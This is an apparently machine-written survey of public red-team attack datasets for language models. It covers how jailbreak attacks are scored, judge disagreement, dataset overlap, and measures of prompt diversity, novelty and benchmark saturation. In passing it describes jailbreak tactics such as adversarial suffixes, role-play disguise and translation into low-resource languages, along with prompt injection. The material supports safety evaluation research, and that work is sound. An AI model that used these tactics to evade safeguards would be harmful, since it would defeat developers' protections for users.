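# Diversity and novelty in red-team attack datasets, and the overuse of public benchmarks

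## What red-team attack datasets contain and how they are scored

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. For large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it mostly means writing text that gets a model to do something its developer has trained it to refuse. A red-team attack dataset is a collection of such texts, or of harmful requests from which an attacker can build them. Researchers and developers run these collections against a model and report how often the attacks succeed. Much of the published work uses a small family of public collections, most of them related to AdvBench, which dates from 2023. Because these collections are public, developers can also train on them and tune against them, so a good score may be weak evidence of how a model would handle an unfamiliar attack. How serious that problem is depends partly on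 how varied the collections are and how much they differ from one another.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation starts from a seed goal, the plainly stated harmful request that an attacker wants fulfilled, such as a request for an email that tricks people into giving up their passwords. The attack prompt is the text the attacker sends. It may be the seed goal unchanged, or the same goal placed in a fictional scene, written in a rarely used language, or combined with a string of characters found by a search algorithm. The target is the model or system under attack, which may include a guardrail, a separate classifier that flags or blocks harmful inputs or outputs. A judge, either a person or another model, then reads the response and decides whether the attack succeeded. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's task as finding any prompt for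 which the judge rules that the target's response fulfils a given goal.

Goals and attack prompts are easily confused because the best-known "attack datasets" consist largely of seed goals, which do little when sent unmodified. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced AdvBench, reports sending 388 of the dataset's goals unmodified to commercial models and getting harmful answers to 1.8% of them from GPT-3.5, 8.0% from GPT-4 and none from Claude 2. Trying several machine-found strings with each of the same goals raised the rates to 86.6%, 46.9% and 2.1%.

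A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user tries to make a model do what it has learned to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that the model processes, such as an email or a web page. Usage varies, and *UnifiedBench*, a 2026 workshop paper by de Sá, de Senna and colleagues, follows a framework from the US standards institute NIST in treating a jailbreak as one form of prompt injection. The distinction is useful in practice because the goals in AdvBench and its main successors come from the user, so a low success rate on them doesn't show whether an assistant would obey an instruction planted in an email.

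Tests also differ in what they attack. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) separates model-level defences, which change the model itself (usually through safety training), from system-level defences, such as filters, which are added around it. A test of a model counts harmful responses, while a test of a filter counts the attack prompts it flags. The filter test also needs harmless prompts, because otherwise a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score. Models can also refuse harmless requests. Chao and colleagues paired each of their 100 harmful goals with a benign request on the same topic. Llama 2, an open-weight chat model from Meta, refused more than 60% of the benign requests with no filter in place, while Vicuna, another open-weight model, refused 9%. Under the design checklist in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), benchmark builders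 should state whether they test the model alone or the model in its surrounding system, and should acknowledge that a score for the model alone does not establish the safety of the whole system.

An evaluation can send every target the same stored prompts or build new ones for each target. HarmBench builds new ones where the attack method allows it. The attack method turns the seed goals into test cases, the target responds, and a classifier scores the responses. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor to produce a single test case against a small model with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the attack that Zou and colleagues devised. Stored prompts take almost no computation by comparison, but they can badly understate what an attacker could do. When Chao and colleagues tested Llama 2 on their 100 goals, a popular hand-written template from an internet forum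 succeeded on none of them, GCG on 3%, and a method that combines a hand-tuned template with random search on 90%. They also note that prompts found against an undefended model and then reused against a defended one give only a lower bound on the worst case.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that the judge counts as successful. Mazeika and colleagues write it as

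$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here *y* is the seed goal, *g* is the attack method that produces the *N* prompts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and *f*_T(*x*ᵢ) is the target's response, cut off after *T* tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The judge *c* returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Suppose a team sends a model four attack prompts for each of 50 seed goals, 200 in all, and the judge marks 30 responses as successful. The attack success rate (ASR) is 30/200, or 15%. Many papers instead count a goal as achieved if any attempt at it succeeds. If the 30 successes fall on 20 different goals, the same responses give an ASR of 20/50, or 40%.

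Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate how the number of attempts affects the chance of success under the any-attempt rule. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A 1% chance per attempt therefore becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but their experiment also found a higher success rate with more attempts. They sent 50 undisguised AdvBench goals to Llama 2, which had an ASR of 0% in the baseline run. When they drew 100 responses to each goal, the ASR was 50% under a fairly strict judge and 100% under a lax one, though some of the responses were incoherent or off topic.

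The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into four low-resource languages and tested them on three models. The attack success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching, 62.7% by a fine-tuned classifier and 2.7% by an LLM with a detailed scoring rubric. Keyword matching calls an attack successful whenever the response contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Of the 50 final responses the team reviewed from Vicuna, 31 had simply translated the request back into English, which keyword matching counts as a success. The team had no human labels to check the rubric-based judge against, so 2.7% can't be taken as the true rate either, but the translated responses show that 96.0% is too high.

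Two comparisons with human ratings give better evidence on judges. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had five labellers rate 1,361 responses and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. On average, string matching scored responses 0.48 higher than the labellers did, while the paper's own judge and the HarmBench classifier were both within about 0.01 of the human ratings. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with expert labels on 300 examples. A rule-based judge agreed with the experts 56% of the time, the HarmBench classifier 78.3%, and GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B more than 90%. The HarmBench classifier looked nearly unbiased in the first study but mediocre in the second, in large part because the second included 100 harmless examples, many of which it flagged as harmful.

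Judges can also disagree because they answer different questions. Mazeika and colleagues count a response as successful if the model clearly tries to do the harmful thing, even if the computer code it writes doesn't work, because they want to measure refusal separately from skill. Souly and colleagues want to know whether the attacker got anything useful. Their judge gives each response the score

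score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where *refused* is 1 or 0, and the judge rates the other two from 1 to 5 before rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. A response rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness becomes (0.75 + 0.25)/2, or 0.5. Souly and colleagues defend the graded scale with the finding that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training also tend to make its answers worse, and a yes-or-no count of refusals misses this entirely.

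Together, these choices can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Zou and colleagues reported that GCG, when tailored to each goal, succeeded on 56% of goals against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Chao and colleagues later measured 3% for the same attack on the same model. They attributed the lower rate mainly to harder goals and a more conservative judge.

### Where the public sets come from

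Zou and colleagues made AdvBench to test GCG. They wrote 50 harmful instructions by hand, then repeatedly showed five of them, chosen at random, to Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, a model without the usual safeguards, and had it write ten more. Their paper gives the total as 500, but later users count 520. Because one model generated nearly the whole set, many of the instructions are repetitive. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 ask for bomb-making instructions. AdvBench also has a second list, of harmful sentences that an attacker must get the target model to reproduce word for word.

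HarmBench followed in early 2024, from a team that included two of AdvBench's authors, Andy Zou and Zifan Wang. It has 510 goals. Two hundred are "standard" goals, short requests modelled on existing sets, including AdvBench and the dataset from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a red-teaming competition. The rest are of newer types, with 100 that ask for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a passage of context and 110 that come with an image. The team wrote the goals, guided by a summary of four AI companies' usage policies. They added context partly because many older goals asked for things that a search engine already supplies. One team member searched Google for answers to random samples of 20 goals and found them for half of the AdvBench sample, but for none of the HarmBench goals with context.

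StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues, appeared in the same month as HarmBench. About 70% of its 313 goals are new, 10% come from AdvBench, another 10% from a collection called DAN, and the rest from other earlier sources. The team kept only goals that leading models refused in plain form and that a person with internet access could give a good answer to within an hour, so that a grader can check the answers and publishing them creates no new danger. JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 goals in ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of them and took 18 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and the 2023 competition. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) lists *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, among the key derivatives of AdvBench and HarmBench.

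These datasets have more in common than wording. HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench all base their idea of harm on AI companies' usage policies, always including OpenAI's, so conduct that those policies leave out tends to be missing from all three. Judges can also depend on another team's data. Souly and colleagues trained a small version of their judge on about 15,000 responses, some 11,000 of which came from the HarmBench team.

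Merged datasets give more weight to their larger sources. UnifiedBench combines all 520 AdvBench goals with 200 from HarmBench, 80 from JailbreakBench and 10 new ones, so AdvBench supplies 64% of the total. It leaves out 20 JailbreakBench goals as duplicates, fewer than the 45 that JailbreakBench lists as borrowed. Part of the gap may be due to rewording and to goals that came from the 2023 competition rather than from HarmBench.

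Scores on these datasets are therefore not independent measurements. A developer who trains a model to refuse AdvBench has also trained it on material related to a sizeable part of JailbreakBench. This overlap may not affect every result. Chao and colleagues found fairly consistent success rates when they split their attack results by the source of the goal, but they tested models from 2023 and early 2024, before these datasets had been in circulation for long.

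### How concentrated the use is

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest count of open datasets on LLM safety, covering 144 published between June 2018 and December 2024. These include tests of social bias and moral judgement as well as attack data. Röttger and colleagues also examined the publications accompanying 29 leading model releases, chosen from a public ranking in July 2024. Only 16 of these reported any quantitative safety results, and 11 of the 16 relied at least partly on undisclosed private data. Across all 29 releases, developers used just 14 of the open datasets, six of them only once.

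Developers most often used TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. AdvBench was not among the most used sets. Only one of the top five came from red teaming, a collection of human attacks that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. These figures are more than two years old, and newer models have since replaced the ones they cover. Still, the figures suggest that the AdvBench family owed its standing more to researchers than to developers' release documents.

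Golchin and Wetter report that more than 5,700 papers cite AdvBench, HarmBench and their key derivatives. This count surely overstates how many papers use the datasets, since a paper may cite Zou and colleagues for GCG without using their data. Still, researchers continue to use AdvBench. A 2026 paper by Nguyen and colleagues ran all its experiments on 50 AdvBench goals, a subset that earlier researchers had selected to avoid duplicates.

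New datasets do not always contain new entries. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their entries from older ones, up from 10 of 43 in 2023. *RedBench*, from 2026, merges 37 existing datasets into 29,362 samples and sorts them into 22 risk categories and 19 domains. This shared scheme makes gaps easier to see, but *RedBench* adds few attacks that were not already public.

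### Why researchers share them

The concentration on a few benchmarks partly solves an earlier problem. Mazeika and colleagues surveyed work on automated red teaming and found at least nine different evaluation setups, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the methods. The length of the response alone could shift the ASR by up to 30% when the judge was a simple string match. HarmBench fixes that length at 512 tokens, while JailbreakBench uses 150 by default. Researchers still can't directly compare a figure from one with a figure from the other, but they can compare attacks on equal terms within each benchmark.

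Sharing also lets others repeat the work. Many early jailbreak papers withheld their prompts or relied on commercial models that changed without notice. Chao and colleagues responded with a public archive of attack prompts, responses and verdicts, and they preferred an open-weight judge to GPT-4 because no outside party can change it. Cost also matters, especially to university groups. Souly and colleagues could run a dozen jailbreaks on their whole dataset and score the results in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar.

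One benchmark builder interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) saw safety benchmarks as a way to hold developers to account by a standard the developers do not control. Others were more sceptical, and one regarded benchmarks that companies publicise as part of a PR campaign. The interviewees said they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations.

Publishing an attack dataset lets developers tune their methods to it, a problem the builders saw from the start. HarmBench sets aside 410 of its 510 goals as a test set and forbids developers to tune attacks or defences on them or on anything with the same meaning. Once the goals are online, this rule depends on good faith. Chao and colleagues bar entrants to their leaderboard from using its judge, so that they don't fit their methods to it. Yet they also recommend their archive of attack prompts as a starting dataset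 for training models to resist jailbreaks.

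## How to measure the diversity and novelty of attack data

A dataset of 500 attack prompts may contain 500 different attacks or one attack in 500 wordings. The attack success rate (ASR) alone doesn't show which, because its formula is the same in both cases. Several other measures do, but they respond to different kinds of variety and can rank the same datasets differently.

### What can vary

*TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three dimensions of diversity in attack data: the wording (lexical diversity), the harm the attacker wants to cause (malicious intent), and how the prompt disguises that harm, for example as role play or in a cipher (jailbreak tactics).

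Language and the number of turns (the messages an attacker sends in one conversation) should be considered separately. Wu and colleagues count translation into a rarely used language as a jailbreak tactic, which makes sense when an English speaker does it to get past a safeguard. But someone who asks a harmful question in their native Zulu isn't disguising anything, and a developer also needs to know how the model responds to that. A dataset of single messages, however varied, can't show whether a model gives in over a long conversation.

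A dataset can be uniform on one dimension and varied on another. Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) deliberately kept the wording almost constant in *HarmLevelBench*. Their 56 questions all begin with "How to" and cover seven topics at eight levels of severity. Human raters judged 33.9% of the attempts on Vicuna 13B successful when the questions were sent plain, and 69.6% when the same questions were placed in a role-play scene. The goals had not changed, so a dataset with only the plain versions would have missed about half of the successes.

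### Comparing prompts with one another

The simplest measure is the near-duplicate share, the fraction of prompts whose similarity to at least one other prompt is above a chosen threshold. Similarity can be based on characters or on meaning. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, cuts each text into overlapping runs of eight characters, then divides the number of runs two texts share by the number that appear in either. Golchin and Wetter instead use embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compare the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

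The near-duplicate share is the fraction of prompts that closely match at least one other prompt in the dataset. Character matching misses paraphrases, while embeddings can rate two prompts as similar even though they differ in one crucial word. There is no generally accepted similarity threshold, and the share tends to rise with the size of the dataset because each prompt has more possible matches. The share also doesn't show how the duplicates are grouped, since it is 100% both for 50 different prompts that each appear twice and for a hundred copies of one prompt.

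Self-BLEU needs no threshold. It uses BLEU, a machine translation measure of the overlap in word sequences between a text and one or more reference texts. The analyst scores each prompt against the others in the dataset and averages the results, so a low value means little repeated wording. Self-BLEU captures only variation in wording. One request translated into 20 languages would score near 0, while 20 unrelated requests that all open with the same stock phrase would score higher and so appear less diverse.

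Mean embedding distance is meant to measure how much prompts differ in meaning. It is one minus the cosine similarity of two prompts, averaged over all pairs. Its main defect is that it rises very little once a dataset is already varied. For example, a large dataset might consist of equal-sized groups, with identical prompts within each group and a cosine similarity of zero between prompts from different groups. The mean distance would be about 0.5 with two groups, 0.9 with ten and 0.98 with fifty, so a fivefold increase in variety from ten groups to fifty would raise it by only 0.08.

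In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures and advised against mean distance, the most widely used. They split diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the texts are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are). For each component, they built series of five datasets that differed only in that component, some from simulated points and others from English Wikipedia sentences, with 10,000 items per dataset. They then checked whether each measure put the five in the right order. Mean distance did fairly well on the simulated points, but its average correlation with the true order roughly halved on the Wikipedia sentences.

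The choice of embedding model also changed the results. Mean distance was weak on both variety and balance with one model, but strong on balance and still weak on variety with another. A model built to represent writing style could not detect differences in topic at all. Reports of diversity in attack data therefore need to name the embedding model used. Su and colleagues' ranking of the measures may not carry over exactly to attack prompts, which they didn't test and which are often shorter and more formulaic than Wikipedia sentences.

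### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that avoids the flattening. It takes a dataset and a similarity function chosen by the user, and gives the effective number of different items in the dataset. For *n* prompts, let *K* be the *n* × *n* table of similarities between every pair, with 1 for each prompt's similarity to itself. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, the score is

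$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

with 0 log 0 taken as 0. The eigenvalues sum to 1, and each is roughly the share of the dataset that lies along one independent direction of variation. The sum in the exponent, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of those shares, which is highest when they are equal.

Suppose a dataset has four prompts that form two identical pairs, and the two pairs have nothing in common. Then

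$$\frac{K}{4}=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues ½, ½, 0 and 0. The entropy is log 2, and the score is exp(log 2) = 2. Four completely different prompts would score 4, and four copies of one prompt would score 1.

Real prompts are rarely completely dissimilar, which lowers the score. If the two pairs have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, perhaps because both begin "Write a tutorial on", the eigenvalues become ¾, ¼, 0 and 0 and the score falls to about 1.75. The score therefore depends on how similarity is defined. A similarity function based on topic and one based on tactic can give the same dataset very different scores, so reporting both is reasonable.

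The score also depends on how much weight rare items get. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the original score, which has order 1, to other orders. Higher orders give more weight to common items. For example, if a set of 100 prompts contains 90 copies of one request and 10 copies of an unrelated one, the score is 1.38 at order 1 and 1.22 at order 2. A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless its order is known.

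The ordinary bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data with replacement, which adds extra duplicates to each sample and so lowers the diversity score. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), which measured the variety of 73 website designs, avoided the bootstrap for this reason and used a method that leaves out one site at a time. It found an effective number of 12.0, with a 95% interval of 9.1 to 15.0.

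In Su and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia sentences, the Vendi Score had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true order, compared with 0.88 for Graph Entropy, which links the texts into a network and measures its structure. They recommend Graph Entropy as the best single choice and the Vendi Score as the next best. Neither measures whether the prompts are good attacks. Friedman and Dieng say users should pair the Vendi Score with a measure of quality. For attack data, that would at least mean checking that each prompt is still a request for something harmful.

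### Coverage and balance

Coverage is the share of items on a defined list, such as harms or tactics, that appear in a dataset. The analyst supplies the list and assigns every prompt to an item. Coverage is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure how the prompts are distributed across the items. A dataset with 91 prompts on one harm and one prompt on each of nine others covers all ten harms.

*ASPIRE* (2026), which describes an automated search for prompt injections against AI agents, reports two measures of balance. The Gini-Simpson index is the chance that two items drawn at random belong to different categories. It equals 1 − Σ*p*ₖ², where *p*ₖ is the share of items in category *k*. For the lopsided dataset above, it is 0.17 out of a maximum of 0.90. Normalized Shannon entropy is the entropy of the shares divided by its largest possible value, and for the same dataset it is 0.22 out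 of a maximum of 1. *ASPIRE* calculates both from confirmed vulnerabilities only, so its figures depend on the target's weaknesses as well as on the variety of the attacks.

A measure of this type misses any harm that is not on its list. *HarmBench* sorts its goals into seven broad categories of harm, while Wu and colleagues used 14 to generate their data and 100 to analyse it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, found that practitioners who reuse a dataset also adopt its definitions of harm. Those who collected attacks from people said that varied participants and scenarios helped coverage, but accepted that human creativity could not guarantee full coverage either.

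Wu and colleagues' comparison of seven datasets shows that a dataset's diversity can differ greatly from one dimension to another. To make their own data, they had an uncensored model write scenarios for each of the 14 categories, derive personas from the scenarios and write harmful questions in each persona's voice. TRIDENT-CORE has 26,311 of these examples, and TRIDENT-EDGE has 18,773 that are also disguised using six jailbreak methods.

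The table gives their self-BLEU figures as published. Each intent figure is the number of equally common categories that would produce the published entropy over 100 categories. Each tactics figure is the average number of tactics per prompt, counting only ten common tactics, and is the sum of the shares of prompts that use each one.

| Dataset | Self-BLEU | Effective intent categories | Tactics per prompt |
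|---|---|---|---|
| AART | 0.13 | 37 | 1.45 |
| AttaQ | 0.08 | 34 | 1.81 |
| Anthropic's human attacks | 0.04 | 46 | 0.92 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.06 | 38 | 1.62 |
| WildBreak | 0.05 | 45 | 2.78 |
| WildChat | 0.04 | 47 | 1.25 |
| TRIDENT (CORE for the first two columns, EDGE for the third) | 0.04 | 74 | 2.59 |

Three datasets tie for the lowest self-BLEU, but their effective number of intents ranges from 46 to 74. Anthropic's collection is among the most varied in wording but has the fewest tactics. The average number of tactics doesn't show how evenly a dataset uses them. Each of the ten tactics appears in at least 16% of WildBreak's prompts, while in TRIDENT-EDGE the shares range from 7% to 61%.

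There are two reasons to discount TRIDENT's own results somewhat. Its pipeline removed questions whose BLEU similarity to earlier ones was too high, so its low self-BLEU is partly a result of that filter. GPT-4o-mini assigned the intent categories, so any quirks in its sorting affect the entropies. However, when Wu and colleagues sorted the data again under two other category schemes, TRIDENT-CORE was still the most evenly spread.

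They also tested whether each dimension matters for training. Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 13% on HarmBench after fine-tuning on 3,000 examples from TRIDENT-CORE, compared with 18% and 20% after fine-tuning on equally large sets with less varied wording. To test tactics, they trained models on the same requests with either a mixture of disguises or just one type, then attacked them with AdvBench goals in a persona disguise. The ASR was 9% with the mixture, compared with 36% and 49% with a single type.

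These results support treating wording and tactics as separate dimensions. But the mixture contained only disguises that had already got past Llama 3.1 8B, so its examples were probably harder as well as more varied, and some of the benefit may come from the added difficulty. A dataset that is good for training also does not necessarily give a more accurate test score.

### Novelty needs a reference set

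Diversity describes how the items in a dataset differ from one another. Novelty describes how an item differs from what came before, and the usual way to express it is the distance to the nearest item in a reference set *R*:

$$\mathrm{novelty}(x;R)=\min_{r\in R} d(x,r)$$

Here *d* is any of the distances above, such as one minus cosine similarity. A dataset's novelty can be the average of these values or the share of prompts whose value exceeds a stated threshold.

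Readers can interpret a novelty score only if they know what the reference set *R* contains, and scores measured against different sets are not directly comparable. A role-play jailbreak might be far from everything in AdvBench, where the prompts are plain requests, but almost identical to an entry in an archive of jailbreaks from internet forums. Adding items to *R* can only lower a prompt's novelty or leave it unchanged, so comparing new attacks with one small dataset can give a higher score than comparing them with everything published.

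Some published figures look like measures of novelty but measure something else. *AutoRed* (2025), which describes a generator of attack prompts, reports how much each prompt differs from its seed prompt and how much the generated prompts differ from one another. A prompt can score well on both and still closely resemble a jailbreak published years earlier. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) notes that some automated attack methods reward attacks that differ from past attempts. The reference set for these methods is therefore the attacker's own history.

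In a more informative check, *FUSE* compares 298 prompts used to test a model's defences with 200 harmful queries from another part of the same evaluation, and finds no pair with a character similarity of 0.50 or more. The two parts therefore don't repeat each other's text, though character matching would not detect prompts that pursue the same goal in different words.

For an evaluation, the most relevant reference set would be everything the target saw in training. Outsiders rarely have that list, and *FUSE* notes that a study cannot measure such exposure from the inside. The practical substitute is to compare attacks with a dated list of public datasets and report novelty separately for intent and tactic, because a single overall distance doesn't show when an attack pursues an old goal with a new tactic.

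A dataset can be high in diversity and low in novelty, or the reverse. A merged dataset such as *RedBench* may be very diverse but has almost no novelty relative to its sources. Five hundred variations on a newly discovered trick would be very novel but not very diverse.

### Audits of AdvBench and HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues counted the distinct goals in earlier datasets when they introduced HarmBench. After removing goals that duplicated others in meaning, partly by hand and partly with software, they found 58 in AdvBench and 510 in HarmBench. AdvBench was not typical of all earlier work, as they found 99 in the dataset from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge and 390 in a collection by Shen and colleagues. The comparison favours HarmBench somewhat, because only HarmBench's 200 standard goals are the same type as AdvBench's.

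Golchin and Wetter, of the data company Labelbox, used embeddings instead. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench prompts had a near-duplicate in the dataset, and more than 11% did at 0.99, where the texts are almost exact copies. At 0.85, only about 11% of the prompts were unique, with no other prompt that similar, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

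The 11% of prompts without a close neighbour come to about 57 of the 520, which is close to Mazeika and colleagues' 58 only by coincidence. Their 58 are distinct goals, many of which occur in several versions. Golchin and Wetter's nearest equivalent to a count of goals is 207, the number of prompts left when they kept one from each group of near-duplicates, at a threshold of 0.9, for their later experiments. The counts of 58 and 207 differ mostly because of how different two requests had to be to count as separate.

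HarmBench did much better in the same audit. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, 16% of its standard goals had a near-duplicate, compared with 3.5% of a GSM8K sample of the same size. Golchin and Wetter also write that HarmBench needs a threshold of 0.9 to reach 85% uniqueness, yet at 0.9 they kept all 200 goals. Both can be true if 0.9 was the first threshold they tried at which uniqueness passed 85%. In that case, no two HarmBench goals have a similarity above 0.9, and its duplication is mild.

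GSM8K is an imperfect comparison for AdvBench because its problems are short stories with their own characters, objects and quantities, while an AdvBench prompt is typically a single instruction with a stock opening. Golchin and Wetter chose an embedding model that should reduce the effect of shared openings, but some of the gap between 11% and 94% probably still reflects the type of text. The matches at 0.95 and 0.99 are harder to attribute to text type, and they agree with what users report. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* described many AdvBench prompts as differing only superficially.

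### What near-duplicates cost in precision

Near-duplicates make an ASR less precise than the number of prompts suggests. If a model refuses one request for bomb-making instructions, it will probably refuse the next, so the second result adds little information. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household. Their standard formula for the effective sample size is

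$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where *n* is the number of prompts, *m* the average number per cluster and ρ the correlation between results in the same cluster. If ρ is 0, the prompts are as good as independent, and if it is 1, every prompt in a cluster has the same result.

AdvBench's 520 prompts in 58 clusters give an *m* of about 9. Assume that ρ is 0.8. The denominator is then about 7.4, and the 520 prompts carry as much information as roughly 70 independent ones. For a measured ASR of 10%, the usual 95% margin of error is

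$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9}{n}}$$

This is 2.6 percentage points with *n* = 520 and 7 with *n* = 70. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 17%, rather than the range of about 7% to 13% that *n* = 520 seemed to imply.

The margin depends on the assumed ρ of 0.8. With ρ at 0.3, it would be 4.7 points. If Golchin and Wetter's 207 groups were the right clusters, it would be 3.8 points even with ρ at 0.8. But the formula assumes clusters of equal size, and unequal clusters lose more information. AdvBench's clusters are certainly unequal, as its 24 bomb-making requests show. A goal that appears 24 times also has 24 times the weight of a goal that appears once, which can raise or lower the ASR itself.

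*FUSE* makes a similar correction to its own data. Of its 200 harmful queries, 38 are redundant at a character similarity of 0.80, which leaves 162. *FUSE* concludes that an interval based on 200 independent queries is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. That factor is probably too small if near-duplicates get the same result, because the redundant queries are concentrated in a few groups, the largest of which has 12 members. If results were identical within each group, the published group sizes would imply an effective sample of about 82 and a factor of 1.56. A factor of 1.11 would be right if the correlation within groups were only about 0.16.

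Deleting the duplicates or averaging within each cluster before averaging across clusters avoids most of this problem. An analyst who wants to keep every prompt can estimate the margin of error by resampling whole clusters instead of single prompts.

### Whether rewording counts as diversity

One could reasonably object to counting AdvBench as 58 goals. Models don't always respond the same way to two versions of a request, and real attackers try several, so a dataset with many wordings may reveal weaknesses that one wording per goal would miss. Mazeika and colleagues accept that different phrasings can be highly informative, but argue that rephrasing belongs to the attack method and that the dataset should contain distinct goals. HarmBench separates the two in this way.

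The reply works when a researcher runs attack methods on the goals. It is weaker when a developer sends the stored goals unchanged, because the test includes only one wording of each. Still, AdvBench is not a good test of wording, because nobody chose its repeated versions to differ in a useful way.

Belkhiter and colleagues object to deduplication for a different reason. The pruned version of AdvBench, with 50 goals, has almost one query per topic, which they say leaves nothing to compare within a topic. Their own questions form tight clusters in an embedding plot, which they count as a strength, although this clustering would lower the diversity score on most of the measures above. The questions within a cluster still differ in severity, and Vicuna complied less often with the more harmful ones under simple and moderately complex attacks.

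A dataset could satisfy both sides by pairing every goal with every wording. Fifty-eight goals in nine planned wordings each would make 522 prompts, nearly the same size as AdvBench. The results would show how much of the variation in success comes from the goal and how much from the wording, and would replace the assumed correlation (ρ) of 0.8 with a measured one. If the objection is right about how much wording matters, results within a goal will differ, ρ will be low, and the extra versions will add information, whereas they will add almost none if ρ is close to 1.

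## Saturation, repeated tuning and changing attacks

An attack set can be varied and new when it appears and still be a poor test two years later. The best-known reason is contamination, where the prompts or close copies end up in a model's training data. But a set can also lose its value without any model training on it, because models may improve until they all pass, developers may keep whichever version of a system happens to score best, or attackers may move on to methods the set doesn't include.

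### When every model passes

An attack set is saturated when nearly all current systems score close to perfect on it, so it no longer separates them. A perfect score looks like strong evidence of safety, but its strength depends on the number of prompts. Suppose a model resists all 100 prompts in a set. If the results are independent and the true ASR on such prompts is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^100. With a true ASR of 3%, that chance is still 4.8%. Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three. After zero successes in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is

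$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A clean run on 100 prompts is therefore compatible with a true ASR of up to about 3%.

Near-duplicates weaken the evidence further. Zero successes on AdvBench's 520 prompts would put the limit at 0.6% if the prompts were independent, but at about 4% if they were equivalent to only 70 independent ones, as in the earlier example.

Comparisons between models are also less reliable. A model with a true ASR of 2% would pass all 100 prompts 13% of the time, and a model with a true ASR of 0.1% would pass them all about 90% of the time, so two models with the same perfect score can have true ASRs that differ twentyfold. A tester needs about 4,700 independent prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true ASRs of 1% and 0.5% at the usual 5% significance level.

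Adding more prompts of the same kind only narrows the margin of error. If every current model refuses plain requests for harmful instructions, a test with ten thousand such requests will measure that refusal precisely but won't show how the models handle disguised requests or long conversations. Testers can distinguish good models from better ones only by using prompts that some of them fail.

### Harder tests from OpenAI and Anthropic

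Developers' private test sets also saturate. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety testing, calls the company's standard test for disallowed content "relatively saturated". The test measures how often a model avoids unsafe output when a user asks for things like hateful content or illicit advice. Recent models scored close to perfect, so the test no longer registered small changes in safety, and OpenAI planned to stop publishing the scores. GPT-5's reasoning model and its predecessor, o3, differed slightly on requests about personal data, but the differences were within the noise.

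OpenAI's replacement, the Production Benchmarks, is a set of deliberately difficult conversations that resemble real traffic. Like the old test, it covers several languages, but most of its conversations run over many turns. It was hard enough to show differences between models. In the category for threatening hate, OpenAI scored o4-mini at 0.724 out of 1 and described gpt-5-main, the faster GPT-5 model, as similar. That was a statistically significant decline from GPT-4o. The same test showed significant improvements over GPT-4o on requests for help with illicit acts.

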